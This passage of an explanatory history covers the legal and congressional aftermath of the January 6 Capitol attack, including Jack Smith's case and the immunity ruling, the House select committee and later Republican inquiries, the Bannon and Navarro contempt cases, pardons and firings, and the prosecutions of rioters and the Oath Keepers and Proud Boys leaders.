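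Smith says he anticipated a weakness in the obstruction charges. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a rioter's case, that the obstruction law covered only tampering with records and other evidence, which undid many charges against people who had entered the Capitol. Jurecic and Parloff wrote that Smith's team thought its own case would survive because it accused Trump of trying to replace real electoral certificates with false ones, and the court had said the law still covered creating false evidence.

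### The immunity ruling

Trump argued that a former president was immune from prosecution for official acts, and that prosecutors could not charge him unless the Senate had first convicted him. Chutkan rejected this in December 2023. A federal appeals court unanimously agreed with her in February 2024. On July 1 the Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024) set aside the appeals court's decision, by 6 to 3, and divided what presidents do into three groups:

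1. Acts within powers that belong to the president alone, such as directing criminal investigations. A former president has absolute immunity for these.
2. Other official acts. A former president is presumed immune, and prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the charge would pose no "dangers of intrusion" on the executive branch.
3. Unofficial acts, for which there is no immunity.

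The second group covers any act not "manifestly or palpably beyond" the president's authority. Judges may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use his immune acts as evidence in a trial over other conduct. Barrett did not join the part of the opinion that restricts evidence.

The majority classified some of the allegations against Trump and left the rest to Chutkan:

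| Alleged conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Pressing Justice Department officials to support the fraud claims | Absolute immunity |
| Pressing Pence to reject or return electoral votes | Presumed immunity, which prosecutors could try to overcome |
| Pressing state officials and organising alternative electors | Chutkan to decide whether official |
| The Ellipse speech and the posts on Twitter | Chutkan to decide, though a president's public statements are usually official |

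The majority reasoned that a president who feared prison might hesitate to make hard decisions, and that prison was a worse threat than the civil suits from which the court had protected presidents since 1982. Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president could now order the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival and be immune from prosecution. Smith later quoted this passage at length in his report.

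The Supreme Court granted Trump only part of what he asked for. It rejected his claim that he could not be prosecuted unless the Senate had first convicted him, finding little support for it in the Constitution. Had the justices accepted that claim, the Senate's 2021 acquittal would have ended the criminal case, even though some of the 43 senators who voted to acquit did so on the understanding that the courts could still deal with Trump.

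On August 27, Smith obtained a new indictment that kept the same four counts but dropped the allegations about the Justice Department. In a brief that Chutkan made public on October 2, he argued that Trump had carried out the remaining alleged acts as a candidate, not as president. She had not ruled on this by Election Day.

### Dismissal and report

The Justice Department has held since 1973 that prosecutors may not charge a sitting president. After Trump won, Smith applied the policy and asked Chutkan to dismiss the case. She dismissed it without prejudice, so in principle prosecutors could bring the charges again after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

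Trump is unlikely to be prosecuted again on these charges after he leaves office. The time limit for most federal crimes is five years, and for these charges it expired in early 2026 unless a court decides that it is paused while the defendant is president. Trump could also try to pardon himself. No president has done that, and no court has ruled on whether such a pardon would be valid.

Smith submitted his report on January 7, 2025 and resigned three days later, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog's *Introduction to Volume one of the Department of Justice Report*. The Justice Department released the 137-page first volume, on the election case, just after midnight on January 14 (McBrien, 2025, *Justice Dept. Releases First Volume of Special Counsel Smith's Final Report*). The second volume, on the classified documents, remains secret. Judge Aileen Cannon, who had handled that case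 in Florida, permanently barred its release in February 2026.

Most of the evidence in the first volume was already public, but Smith also disclosed that his office had tentatively concluded that it could justify charging some of Trump's co-conspirators. It never made a final decision because of the election. The investigation of them stopped along with Trump's, although none of them had a president's immunity.

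Apart from deterring future presidents, Smith wanted to prosecute Trump because he thought it would be unfair to punish the followers and leave out the person he considered most responsible. By then the department had charged more than 1,500 people over the attack. Many had told judges that they went to the Capitol because Trump asked them to, and one judge told a defendant, "I think you were a pawn."

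### Did the Justice Department start too late?

The 2024 election took place 1,399 days after the attack. Smith's appointment came 681 days after the attack, the indictment 256 days later, and the election 462 days after that.

Critics of Garland, including some members of the House select committee, blame the first period, when federal prosecutors began with the rioters and worked upward. The Washington Post reported in June 2023 that senior officials had turned down an early proposal to investigate people close to Trump, and that the FBI took more than a year to open a formal investigation of the alternative electors, even though they had met openly in December 2020. In March 2022, weeks before that investigation opened, a federal judge in California ruling on a dispute over a lawyer's emails wrote that Trump had "more likely than not" committed crimes.

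Garland said in a January 2022 speech that investigators resolve simpler cases first because these provide evidence for more complicated ones. Prosecutors often approach organised crime this way, but the method fits this case less well because much of the evidence about the electors came from lawyers, campaign staff and state officials whom the rioters had never met.

His defenders have a better argument in the litigation that followed, because an earlier start would have met the same resistance. Trump invoked executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential, to block testimony by 14 witnesses. Most of those disputes ran from August 2022 to March 2023, and according to Jurecic and Parloff, one judge called Trump's effort an "obvious" attempt at delay. Pence and Representative Scott Perry objected separately, citing the Constitution's protections for legislators.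 Twitter resisted a search warrant for Trump's account.

If the grand jury had indicted Trump in August 2022 and every later step had taken just as long, the immunity ruling would have come 16 months before the election instead of four. Chutkan would still have had to decide which allegations were covered by immunity, and Trump could have appealed again before trial. His first immunity appeal took about seven months. A trial before the election would have been likely, though not certain.

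The Supreme Court also added to the delay. In December 2023 Smith asked the justices to decide the immunity question before the appeals court ruled, and they refused. They agreed to hear it on February 28 and ruled 124 days later. In the Colorado case, where delay threatened to hurt Trump, they ruled in 59 days. Some of the difference is explained by the immunity question being broader and new to the Court. The Colorado case also faced a primary date, but Chutkan had scheduled Trump's trial for the same week.

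A verdict before the election might not have lasted either. A conviction on these charges would not have barred Trump from office, and he won in 2024 after a New York jury had convicted him of 34 felonies in an unrelated case. If a federal jury had also convicted him, his appeal would probably still have been pending when he took office, and his own appointees would have been in charge of defending the conviction. The delay did, however, prevent a public trial that might have changed some votes.

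### Was the prosecution improper?

Many Republicans think Smith should never have brought the case. He has defended it before Congress three times. He testified behind closed doors on December 17, 2025 (Michigan Public, *Jack Smith defends his prosecutions of Trump in closed-door session in Congress*, 2025), at a public House hearing on January 22, 2026, and before the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2026. The Senate hearing split along party lines, according to Tucker and Durkin Richer's *Ex-Trump prosecutor Smith forcefully defends investigations as Republicans assail his team's tactics* (2026).

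The broadest complaint is that the Biden administration used the courts against its main opponent during a campaign. In *Statement of Jack Smith* (2026), Smith replies that he would prosecute a former president on the same facts today, whichever party that president belonged to. This cannot settle the question of motive, but the case did not rest on his word. Grand jurors approved the charges, and a conviction would have required a unanimous jury. Smith also wanted the trial over before the summer, while Trump's side asked for a trial in 2026, which makes the timing look less like a plan to influence the election.

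Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, argued more narrowly that Smith's detailed October 2024 brief was "in tension with" the department's practice of avoiding inflammatory steps within 60 days of an election. Smith wrote that the practice applies only before an indictment, after which the judge sets the schedule, and that the department's Public Integrity Section had confirmed this. His office therefore seems to have followed the practice as the department understood it, though voters could not have known this because nobody had explained the practice to them.

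Republicans have been angriest about phone records. Smith's team used a grand jury subpoena to get call logs for nine members of Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Trump Prosecutor Smith Defends Lawmaker Call Records Subpoena* (2025). The logs show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said, according to CBS News' *Jack Smith, ex-special counsel, to testify about Trump probes*. Investigators had reason to want them because Trump and his allies were calling members of Congress during the attack. Deese reported in July 2026, in *Jack Smith’s legacy under scrutiny as questions mount over Trump case tactics*, that Justice Department material showed the team had also gained access to lawmakers' text messages. That is more serious because messages can reveal the legislative discussions that the Constitution protects.

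The objections with the most legal weight came from judges. According to KEYT, a California television station, Representative Kevin Kiley pointed out at the January hearing that courts had reversed some of Smith's moves. An appeals court had narrowed the order limiting what Trump could say about the case, and the Supreme Court had ruled that Trump was immune for some of the conduct in the original indictment. Smith had relied on the Justice Department's longstanding assumption that no such immunity existed, so he was wrong about the law only in hindsight. In July 2024 Cannon dismissed the documents case, ruling that Smith's appointment was unlawful. Other courts had upheld special counsels before, and her ruling did not bind Chutkan.

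This means Smith might have lost part of the case on appeal even after a guilty verdict, but it doesn't show that the evidence against Trump was false.

In January 2026 Trump accused the prosecutor, Jack Smith, of perjury. In July Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the Justice Department to charge Smith over his December 2025 deposition testimony about the phone records. Former prosecutors said in CBS News' *Ex-prosecutors say House GOP's Jack Smith criminal referral fails* that such a case would be hard to win.

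At the Senate hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri again accused Smith of perjury, using text messages the Justice Department had supplied. He claimed they placed Smith at an Atlanta Hawks basketball game and suggested a link to Georgia's separate prosecution of Trump. Smith explained that he had gone to a women's college game in Maryland, where the Iowa Hawkeyes were the visiting team. American Oversight's *Watchdog Investigating DOJ and FBI Coordination with Lawmakers*, a statement from a group that has sued for the release of Smith's second volume, recounts the episode. Committee staff had warned Schmitt's office before the hearing that nobody had verified the material.

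## The House investigation and the later inquiries into the investigators

No criminal jury heard the evidence against Trump over the 2020 election, so the fullest public account of it came from Congress. A House select committee spent about eighteen months gathering evidence and published its report in December 2022. Republicans took control of the House within two weeks, and the committee was itself soon under investigation.

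### From a commission to a select committee

At first, members of both parties wanted an independent commission like the one that studied the September 11 attacks. Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, and John Katko, one of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump, negotiated a bill to create one. Each party's leaders would choose five commissioners, and neither side could issue a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over records) without some support from the other. The commission would have to report by the end of 2021.

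McCarthy had asked Katko to negotiate and got most of what he wanted, but then opposed the bill. The House passed it on May 19, 2021, by 252 to 175, with 35 Republicans in favour. In the Senate, McConnell argued that the Justice Department and Senate committees were already investigating. His deputy, John Thune, was more open about the worry that a commission would keep voters thinking about 2020 while Republicans campaigned for 2022.

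Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block them. On May 28 the commission bill got 54, including six from Republicans, and 35 senators voted against it. Eleven were absent, but only two of them were Democrats.

Speaker Nancy Pelosi then turned to a select committee, which needed only a majority vote in the House. Cheney and Kinzinger were the only Republicans to vote for it. Pelosi could appoint 13 members, five of them after consulting McCarthy. She accepted three of his five choices, including one who had voted against Biden's electors, but rejected Jim Jordan and Jim Banks, citing their statements and actions. Jordan was a likely witness because he had spoken to Trump on January 6. McCarthy withdrew all five names, and the committee went ahead with seven Democrats, Cheney and Kinzinger. Thompson chaired it, and Cheney was vice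 chair.

Pelosi called the rejection unprecedented, and Republicans have complained about it ever since. But McCarthy's withdrawal meant that nobody loyal to Trump could question witnesses, see the evidence early or write a dissent. Trump later called the withdrawal a bad decision.

### What the committee did

The committee interviewed more than 1,000 people, issued more than 100 subpoenas and collected over a million pages of documents. Trump sued to keep his White House records from the committee, but in January 2022 the Supreme Court refused to block their release. Most of the important witnesses were Republicans who had worked for Trump or supported him, such as his former attorney general, William Barr. More than 30 witnesses invoked their right not to incriminate themselves.

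Four police officers testified at the opening hearing in July 2021. The committee held nine more hearings between June and October 2022, and a former president of ABC News helped it edit recorded interviews into a narrative for television. About 20 million people watched the first of the 2022 hearings.

At its last public meeting, on December 19, 2022, the committee referred Trump to the Justice Department for four possible crimes: obstructing an official proceeding, conspiring to defraud the United States, conspiring to make false statements, and assisting an insurrection. It also referred John Eastman, the lawyer who had promoted the plan for Pence. The referrals had no legal force. Smith later charged Trump with obstruction and conspiracy to defraud, but not with the other two crimes. He wrote that the committee's material made up only a small part of his evidence.

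The committee had also subpoenaed five House Republicans, including McCarthy and Jordan, and none of them testified. It referred four of them to the House Ethics Committee, which took no public action. The select committee withdrew its subpoena to Trump in its final week.

### The recommendations

The 845-page report, published on December 22, ended with eleven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Outcome by December 2026 |
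|---|---|
| Reform the counting of electoral votes | Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022 |
| Give the joint session the highest level of federal event security | The Department of Homeland Security did so for January 2025, but no law requires it to do so again |
| Hold criminals and unethical lawyers accountable | Partial: Smith charged Trump but dropped the case, and professional bodies disciplined several lawyers |
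| Strengthen oversight of the Capitol Police | Partial: House and Senate committees jointly questioned the force's governing board in 2023 |
| Pursue a government-wide strategy against violent extremism | The Biden administration had one, but the Trump administration cut prevention programmes in 2025 |
| Create a procedure for disqualifying people under Section 3 | No law |
| Consider heavier penalties for obstructing the transfer of power | No law |
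| Let the House enforce its subpoenas through civil suits | No law |
| Increase penalties for threatening election workers | No law |
| Examine how media companies contribute to radicalisation | No law |
| Review the Insurrection Act, which lets presidents use troops at home | No change to the act |

Congress passed only one of the laws the committee wanted, and a bipartisan group of senators had already drafted a version of it before the report came out. The other proposals reached a House that Republicans were about to control. The failure to create a procedure for enforcing Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment mattered most, because fifteen months after the report, *Trump v. Anderson* barred states from enforcing it against federal candidates.

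### The contempt cases

The House voted to hold four of Trump's former aides in contempt for defying subpoenas, but it could not prosecute them itself. The Justice Department charged Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, and Peter Navarro, a trade adviser. It declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's last chief of staff, or his deputy Dan Scavino, who had both negotiated with the committee and had stronger claims to confidentiality.

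Juries convicted Bannon in 2022 and Navarro in 2023, each on two misdemeanour counts. Both served four months in prison in 2024, before Trump could have pardoned them, so they have since tried to get the convictions erased.

In February 2026 the Justice Department asked to have Bannon's case dismissed. The Supreme Court helped in April by issuing a brief order that set aside the ruling upholding his conviction (ABA Journal). No justice recorded a dissent (CBS News' *Supreme Court clears path for dismissal of Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress*). But federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to dismiss a case, and on August 26 the trial judge, a Trump appointee, refused (ABC News' *Judge declines to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal contempt conviction* (2026)). His refusal left the department free to try again, which it did on November 5 (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's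 contempt conviction* (2026)).

Judge Mehta granted a similar request in the Rhodes case the same month. The need for a judge's permission is evidently a weak check, since it delayed the reversal in one case and did not stop it in the other.

The Justice Department had stopped defending Navarro's conviction, but he continued his appeal because he wanted a ruling on executive privilege, according to Deese's *Peter Navarro seeks 'precedent for years to come' with renewed contempt fight* (2026). The appeals court ruled against him on July 21, 2026. Navarro claimed that he had refused to cooperate on Trump's instruction, given by phone in a call lasting three minutes, though some of what the committee wanted was already in Navarro's own book. CNN's *Appeals court rejects Peter Navarro’s push to overturn his conviction* (2026) reports that the judges found no record of such an instruction and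 noted that Navarro had claimed privilege before he saw the subpoena.

Democratic presidents had appointed all three judges on the panel. But when Navarro asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, none of its judges, who include Trump appointees, called for a vote (Washington Examiner's *Appeals court denies Peter Navarro bid to rehear contempt challenge*). In October he asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

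Navarro's appeal has so far strengthened congressional subpoenas. Just Security's *The Scope of Executive Privilege* explains that the ruling reaffirmed that executive privilege belongs to the president alone, and that a witness who wrongly believes he is excused can still be guilty of contempt. Deese (2026) noted in *Peter Navarro asks Supreme Court to review contempt-of-Congress conviction* that Trump officials were by then preparing for subpoenas from Democrats.

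### Criticisms of the committee and the Loudermilk inquiries

Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, led the House's reinvestigation from 2023. He had a personal stake in it because the select committee had publicly questioned him about a tour of the House office buildings he gave on January 5, 2021. The Capitol Police had found nothing suspicious about the tour.

In an interim report in December 2024, Loudermilk recommended that the FBI investigate Cheney for witness tampering. She had exchanged messages with Cassidy Hutchinson, a former aide to Meadows, without the knowledge of Hutchinson's lawyer, whom a Trump-aligned group was paying. Hutchinson then changed lawyers and gave more damaging testimony. Cheney called the report a malicious attack on the truth. The contact was unwise for someone leading an investigation, but talking to a willing witness is tampering only if it involves pressure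 to lie or stay silent, and Loudermilk did not show that Cheney applied any.

Loudermilk had a stronger case about one of Hutchinson's stories. She testified that, according to a colleague, Trump had lunged for the steering wheel when the Secret Service refused to drive him to the Capitol. The driver told the committee months later that Trump had not reached for the wheel, though he agreed that Trump had insisted on going. The public did not see the transcript of the driver's interview until Loudermilk released it in 2024. The committee had sent it to the Department of Homeland Security for a security review. The committee's report left the dispute unresolved, but the committee had let Hutchinson's vivid second-hand account stand on television.

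Republicans also accused the committee of destroying evidence, and Trump claimed it had deleted everything. The committee did not archive many of the video recordings of its interviews, which Thompson said it had no duty to keep. It did publish hundreds of transcripts, so readers can still check most of what witnesses said, but the missing video makes it harder to judge how they behaved.

Critics also objected more broadly that the committee worked like a prosecution without a defence, since it chose which clips to show and nobody cross-examined the witnesses. Its members replied that Republicans had rejected an evenly divided commission and that the most damaging evidence came from Trump's own staff. Both points are fair, but neither makes up for the lack of cross-examination. The report is more reliable where documents or several witnesses support it than where it relies on one person's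 memory.

Some of the committee's own staff complained that Cheney's focus on Trump had pushed aside the failures of police and intelligence agencies. Loudermilk did his most useful work on those security failures. The National Guard took more than three hours to reach the Capitol after the police asked for help, and the select committee blamed the delay mostly on confusion. Loudermilk collected testimony from Guard officers who said Pentagon leaders had held them back out of concern for how soldiers at the Capitol would look. This is a real disagreement about the evidence, but it has no bearing on what Trump did in the two months before the attack.

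In September 2025 the House created a select subcommittee under Loudermilk to investigate the "remaining questions" about the attack. Speaker Mike Johnson said it would uncover the "full truth" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It held its first hearing in January 2026. On the fifth anniversary, Democrats held a separate event with former members of the original committee. By then, some Republicans were blaming the attack on far-left activists, a claim for which KSL's *Democrats warn of 'whitewash' 5 years after Capitol attack* found no evidence.

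### Biden's pardons for the committee

Trump said in December 2024 that the committee's members should go to jail. On January 20, 2025, in his last hours in office, Biden gave pre-emptive pardons, issued before any charge, to the members, their staff and the police officers who had testified. The pardons covered any federal offence connected with the committee's work. Two members, Kinzinger and Adam Schiff, had said they did not want pardons, which Schiff thought would set a bad precedent.

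In March 2025 Trump declared the pardons void, saying that an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures, had signed them without Biden's knowledge. Biden said he had made every decision himself. The Constitution does not require a president to sign a pardon by hand, and the Justice Department advised in 2005 that a president could tell an aide to add his signature even to a bill. A president has no recognised power to cancel a predecessor's completed pardon, so Trump's declaration changed nothing by itself. If prosecutors charged one of the members, a court would have to decide whether the pardon was valid.

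Pardons are easy to issue and hard to reverse. Biden pardoned the investigators to protect them on the same day that Trump used pardons to free the people they had investigated.

### The prosecutors and agents

Pardons could not protect government employees from losing their jobs. In the last week of January 2025, the Justice Department fired more than a dozen lawyers who had worked for Smith. Its acting head said he could not trust them to carry out the president's agenda. The department then fired more than a dozen prosecutors it had hired for the January 6 cases. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, said the previous administration had improperly made their temporary jobs permanent after the election.

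Bove also demanded a list of everyone at the FBI who had worked on the cases. The bureau eventually handed over details of about 5,000 employees, at first identifying them by staff number instead of name. Agents sued, fearing that pardoned rioters would come after them, and the department agreed not to publish the list without advance notice. It removed several senior officials, including Brian Driscoll, who had resisted the demand as acting FBI director, but it did not fire the agents en masse.

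The firings continued through 2025. In October the Justice Department suspended two prosecutors who had described the attackers as a "mob of rioters" in a sentencing memo for a pardoned defendant's later crimes. It filed a new version that did not mention January 6, but reporters already had copies of the original.

House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ahead of 5th Anniversary of January 6 Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2026) contrasts these careers with those of people who promoted the fraud claims or joined the attack and later got government jobs. The committee's Democrats are Trump's political opponents, but the pattern they describe is real. For example, one Justice Department adviser is a former FBI agent whom prosecutors had charged with urging rioters to kill police officers.

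The administration says it is ending political prosecutions. If that were the aim, it would have looked for misconduct in particular cases, but most of the agents on the list had only done work their supervisors assigned. Officials now have reason to hesitate before accepting a similar assignment, and that fear would be hard to remove even if a later president rehired the people who lost their jobs.

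### The White House page and the police plaque

On the fifth anniversary of the attack, the White House published its own history, *January 6*, which describes a "peaceful protest turned tragedy," blames "Deep State entrapment" and praises the pardons. The administration wrote that Democrats "staged the real insurrection" by certifying a fraudulent election (quoted in States Newsroom, 2026).

In fact, a Republican-controlled Senate rejected the objections to Biden's electors, and Pence announced the result. The claim of entrapment has slightly more support, because the Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that 26 FBI informants were in Washington that day and four of them entered the Capitol. But the FBI had asked only three of the 26 to be there and had not authorised any of them to break the law or encourage others to. The inspector general found no undercover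 FBI employees in the crowd.

The struggle over how to remember the day extended to a memorial at the Capitol. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring a plaque within a year to honour the officers who had defended the building. The deadline passed after Republicans had taken over the House, and the finished plaque went into storage. Two officers, Harry Dunn and Daniel Hodges, sued in 2025. The Justice Department replied that Congress had already recognised the police and that a plaque would not stop the threats the officers were receiving, according to NewsRadio WKCY's *A Jan. 6 Memorial Was Approved* (2026). Democrats hung replicas outside their offices.

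*Dems Reveal Plot to Eternally Shame Trump* (van Brugen, 2026) recounts that Johnson's office called the law "not implementable" in January 2026. One practical difficulty was that the law required the names of thousands of officers. Days later, the Senate unanimously told the Capitol's staff to display the plaque on the Senate side of the building. The staff put it up in a basement hallway in March. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the Capitol, complained in the Missoula Current that tours could not go there and that it was "an emergency exit only."

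The plaque law remained in force, but House leaders did not carry it out. Because the law set no penalty for ignoring it, the leaders of one chamber could spend three years holding up a measure that both chambers and a president had approved.

### The 2026 elections and the next investigations

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They expect to hold 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *Democrats eye sweeping probes of Trump and his allies* (Stanton, 2026). Their House majority is large enough to impeach Trump again, but convicting him in the Senate would take the votes of at least 11 Republicans.

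January 6 is not at the top of their agenda. Among the main subjects that committee staff gave in NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) were the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the Trump family's business interests and the conduct of immigration agents. Plans that concern the attack more directly are smaller:

- Jamie Raskin, who will lead the House Judiciary Committee, wants to investigate intermediaries who use their connections to Trump to get clients clemency, as Carter (2026), in *Raskin sets sights on Trump ‘pardon brokers’ as part of investigative agenda*, reported.
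- Morelle plans to move the plaque to a place where visitors will see it.
- Democrats may pass resolutions condemning the January 6 pardons and are considering bills to keep public money from the people who received them.
- The House is preparing to mark the attack's sixth anniversary, and committees are hiring from among the prosecutors whom the Justice Department fired (Raw Story's *Dems prepare to rip open old wounds* (2026)).

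The new majority will have trouble forcing anyone to cooperate. Trump's own Justice Department would have to bring any contempt charges. Democrats have said they will go to court if the White House evades subpoenas, according to *Democrats pledge ‘aggressive’ oversight agenda of Trump* (Bullis, 2026). They would do so without the civil enforcement law that the select committee had recommended. The conservative lawyer Jonathan Turley told Stanton that two years was too short to settle such fights.

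The earlier January 6 investigations led to prison for Bannon and Navarro, but to almost no legal consequences for the officials the select committee considered most responsible. Neama Rahmani, a former prosecutor, overstated this when he told Stanton that the investigations had produced "really no legal fallout." Shanlon Wu, another former prosecutor, gave Stanton a good reason to investigate anyway: it would create a "full record" that a later Justice Department could use.

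The select committee's record has outlasted Cheney's and Kinzinger's careers in Congress, and no official can withdraw the report because libraries, news organisations and readers around the world have copied it. The committee also recorded the testimony of Trump's aides, often under oath, while their memories were fresh and before loyalty or fear could change their accounts. The Colorado judge who found in 2023 that Trump had engaged in insurrection admitted some of the committee's findings as evidence.

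Publishing a record makes it harder to suppress because other people can keep copies. In 2025, the Justice Department took down its public database of January 6 defendants, but journalists and researchers had their own copies. Cannon's order is enough to keep the second volume of Smith's report secret because nobody outside the government has a copy.

Documenting an attack does not ensure that people will believe the findings or that anyone will be punished. The share of Americans who held Trump largely responsible for the attack fell between 2021 and 2023, the period in which the committee held its televised hearings and published its report. The five-year limit for bringing charges has also run out for most crimes committed on January 6, though an administration that takes office in January 2029 could still bring charges over conduct during much of Trump's second term.

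## The prosecution of the participants, 2021 to January 2025

While Congress investigated Trump and his advisers, federal prosecutors charged the people who had gone to the Capitol. The investigation was the largest in the Justice Department's history by number of defendants. The cases all went to the federal court in Washington, but prosecutors from around the country helped. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California alone handled more than 60 cases and nine trials, according to its *San Diego Trial Team Plays Critical Role in Landmark DOJ Effort* (2025). Prosecutors were still working on the cases when Trump granted the defendants clemency on January 20, 2025.

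### The last official figures

The U.S. Department of Justice's *48 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on U.S. Capitol* (2025) gives approximate totals as of January 3, 2025:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Charged in federal court | 1,583 |
| Pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours | 682 |
| Pleaded guilty to felonies | 327 |
| Found guilty at contested trials | 221 |
| Convicted on facts agreed with prosecutors | 40 |
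| Sentenced | 1,100 |
| Sentenced to jail or prison | 667 |
| Sentenced to home detention instead | 145 |

The convictions add up to 1,270, which leaves about 313 defendants who had not been convicted. Most of them had cases pending. The others had died, fled, or won a dismissal or an acquittal, but the department did not publish separate totals for these groups. The Associated Press counted only two defendants acquitted of every charge, both by judges in trials without a jury.

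Prosecutors charged about 608 people with assaulting, resisting or impeding officers, or with obstructing them during a civil disorder. Some of the 608 had only resisted or got in the way, so news reports that 600 people were accused of assaulting police, which were common, gave too high a number. About 174 faced the more serious charge of using a dangerous weapon or badly injuring an officer. The weapons that prosecutors proved in court included firearms, tasers, a sword, hockey sticks and stolen riot shields.

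More than half of the people convicted had pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours, and about 290 of those sentenced received no jail, prison or home detention.

### How investigators identified people

Police arrested few people at the Capitol that day, so the FBI had to work out afterwards who had been there. It had a huge amount of video from security cameras, police body cameras, journalists and the rioters. The bureau published pictures of suspects and received hundreds of thousands of tips, some from people who knew the suspects well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Richard Michetti of Pennsylvania was turned in by his ex-girlfriend after he called her a moron for not believing that Democrats had stolen the election.

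Volunteers who called themselves "sedition hunters" matched faces and clothing across thousands of clips, and often identified people before the FBI did. Google also gave investigators the locations of phones in and around the building, under a warrant. Defendants objected that such warrants include people who have done nothing wrong, but a judge upheld this one in 2023, partly because almost nobody in the restricted area that afternoon had a lawful reason to be there.

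### How prosecutors graded the charges

Prosecutors charged every defendant with trespass or disorderly conduct. They added other charges based on what each defendant had done and what they could prove about the defendant's intent.

| Offence | Maximum sentence | People charged |
|---|---|---|
| Disorderly conduct or parading in the Capitol | 6 months | Most defendants |
| Entering a restricted area | 1 year, or 10 with a dangerous weapon | Most defendants, 180 of them with a weapon |
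| Interfering with police during a civil disorder | 5 years | Part of the 608 |
| Assaulting an officer | 8 years, or 20 with a weapon or injury | Part of the 608 |
| Obstructing an official proceeding | 20 years | At least 355 |
| Seditious conspiracy | 20 years | 18 |

People who walked in through an open door, took photographs and left usually faced only misdemeanour charges. Those who fought the police received most of the long sentences. David Dempsey of California was sentenced to 20 years in prison in August 2024 for attacking officers with poles, pepper spray and other objects.

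Pompilio (2024), in *Supreme Court Rules in Fischer v. U.S*, reported that 355 people were charged with obstruction. Prosecutors used the charge against people they thought had meant to stop the count, including some who had not hit anyone. It carried the same maximum sentence as seditious conspiracy and was easier to prove, since it required neither a plot nor force.

### The Oath Keepers trials

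The Oath Keepers recruited mainly former soldiers and police officers. In January 2022 a grand jury indicted Rhodes and ten others for seditious conspiracy. No jury had convicted anyone of that crime in more than 25 years, according to Keppler (2024) in *Breathing New Life Into an Old Statute*, and during that time prosecutors had tried and failed to convict members of a Michigan militia of it.

Prosecutors charged the Oath Keepers with seditious conspiracy but did not accuse them of plotting to overthrow the government, which the statute also covers (U.S. Code, *Seditious conspiracy*, 2021). They had to prove that at least two people had agreed to use force to oppose the government's authority or to hinder the execution of the laws on the transfer of power. When the jurors asked about the charge, Judge Mehta referred them to his written instructions, under which "an agreement to merely violate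 the law is not sufficient" (Law & Crime, *Jurors Have Questions About the Justice Department's Most Serious Count*).

Defence lawyers had tried to have the case dismissed before trial by arguing that Congress makes laws and only the executive branch executes them, so nobody could have hindered the "execution" of a law on January 6. Judge Mehta rejected this argument, and the judge in the Proud Boys case later did the same, reasoning that Congress carries out the election laws when it counts the votes.

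Much of the evidence was the defendants' own messages. Two days after the 2020 election Rhodes wrote, "We are not getting through this without a civil war." The group left guns at a Virginia hotel with a team it called a quick reaction force, and one defendant tried to find a boat to carry the guns across the Potomac. Rhodes stayed outside the Capitol on January 6, but phone records showed a call between him and Kelly Meggs, the Florida chapter's leader, just before Meggs led a line of members up the steps and inside. Days later a man secretly recorded Rhodes saying that they should have brought rifles. The indictment alleged, as Lawfare noted, that Rhodes spent about $17,500 on weapons and ammunition in the week after the attack.

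The defence did not dispute most of this. Its lawyers said the messages were bluster, that the group had kept similar teams on standby at earlier rallies, and that the members were waiting for Trump to call on them under the Insurrection Act. Even two Oath Keepers who had pleaded guilty and testified for the government said there had been no specific plan to storm the Capitol. They described an unspoken agreement to do whatever was necessary to keep Biden out of office, according to Michigan Public's *Oath Keepers founder Stewart Rhodes convicted of seditious conspiracy* (2022).

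On November 29, 2022, after an eight-week trial, the jury convicted Rhodes and Meggs of seditious conspiracy and acquitted the other three defendants of that charge. It convicted all five of obstructing the electoral vote count. Keppler thinks the split shows that the jurors weighed the evidence against each person instead of reacting to the attack as a whole.

This is harder to accept fully because in January 2023 a second jury convicted four more Oath Keepers of seditious conspiracy, although prosecutors considered them less culpable than the first five defendants. The second jury heard new testimony that Meggs had explicitly told the group to stop the count, but the difference in verdicts may also have depended on who sat on each jury.

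Mehta separated the leaders from the followers more clearly in his sentences. He gave Rhodes 18 years in prison and Meggs 12, but gave the four defendants from the second trial between three and four and a half years. Prosecutors had sought 25 years for Rhodes, who told the judge he was a "political prisoner" (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Oath Keepers founder Stewart Rhodes sentenced to 18 years in prison*).

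### The Proud Boys trial

Enrique Tarrio, the national chairman of the Proud Boys, was not in Washington during the attack. Police had arrested him two days earlier for burning a stolen Black Lives Matter banner, and a judge had ordered him to leave the city. Prosecutors therefore had to connect him to the violence through what he had organised beforehand and what he said about it.

In December 2020 Tarrio set up a special chapter called the "Ministry of Self Defense," whose leaders picked reliable members for January 6. Someone sent him a plan for occupying federal buildings, and he replied that he was not playing games. On the morning of the attack, three of his co-defendants led nearly 200 people to the Capitol before Trump began to speak. At 2:11 p.m. Dominic Pezzola, a member of the group, smashed the window that the first rioters climbed through. "Make no mistake," Tarrio told other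 leaders that day, "we did this" (U.S. Department of Justice).

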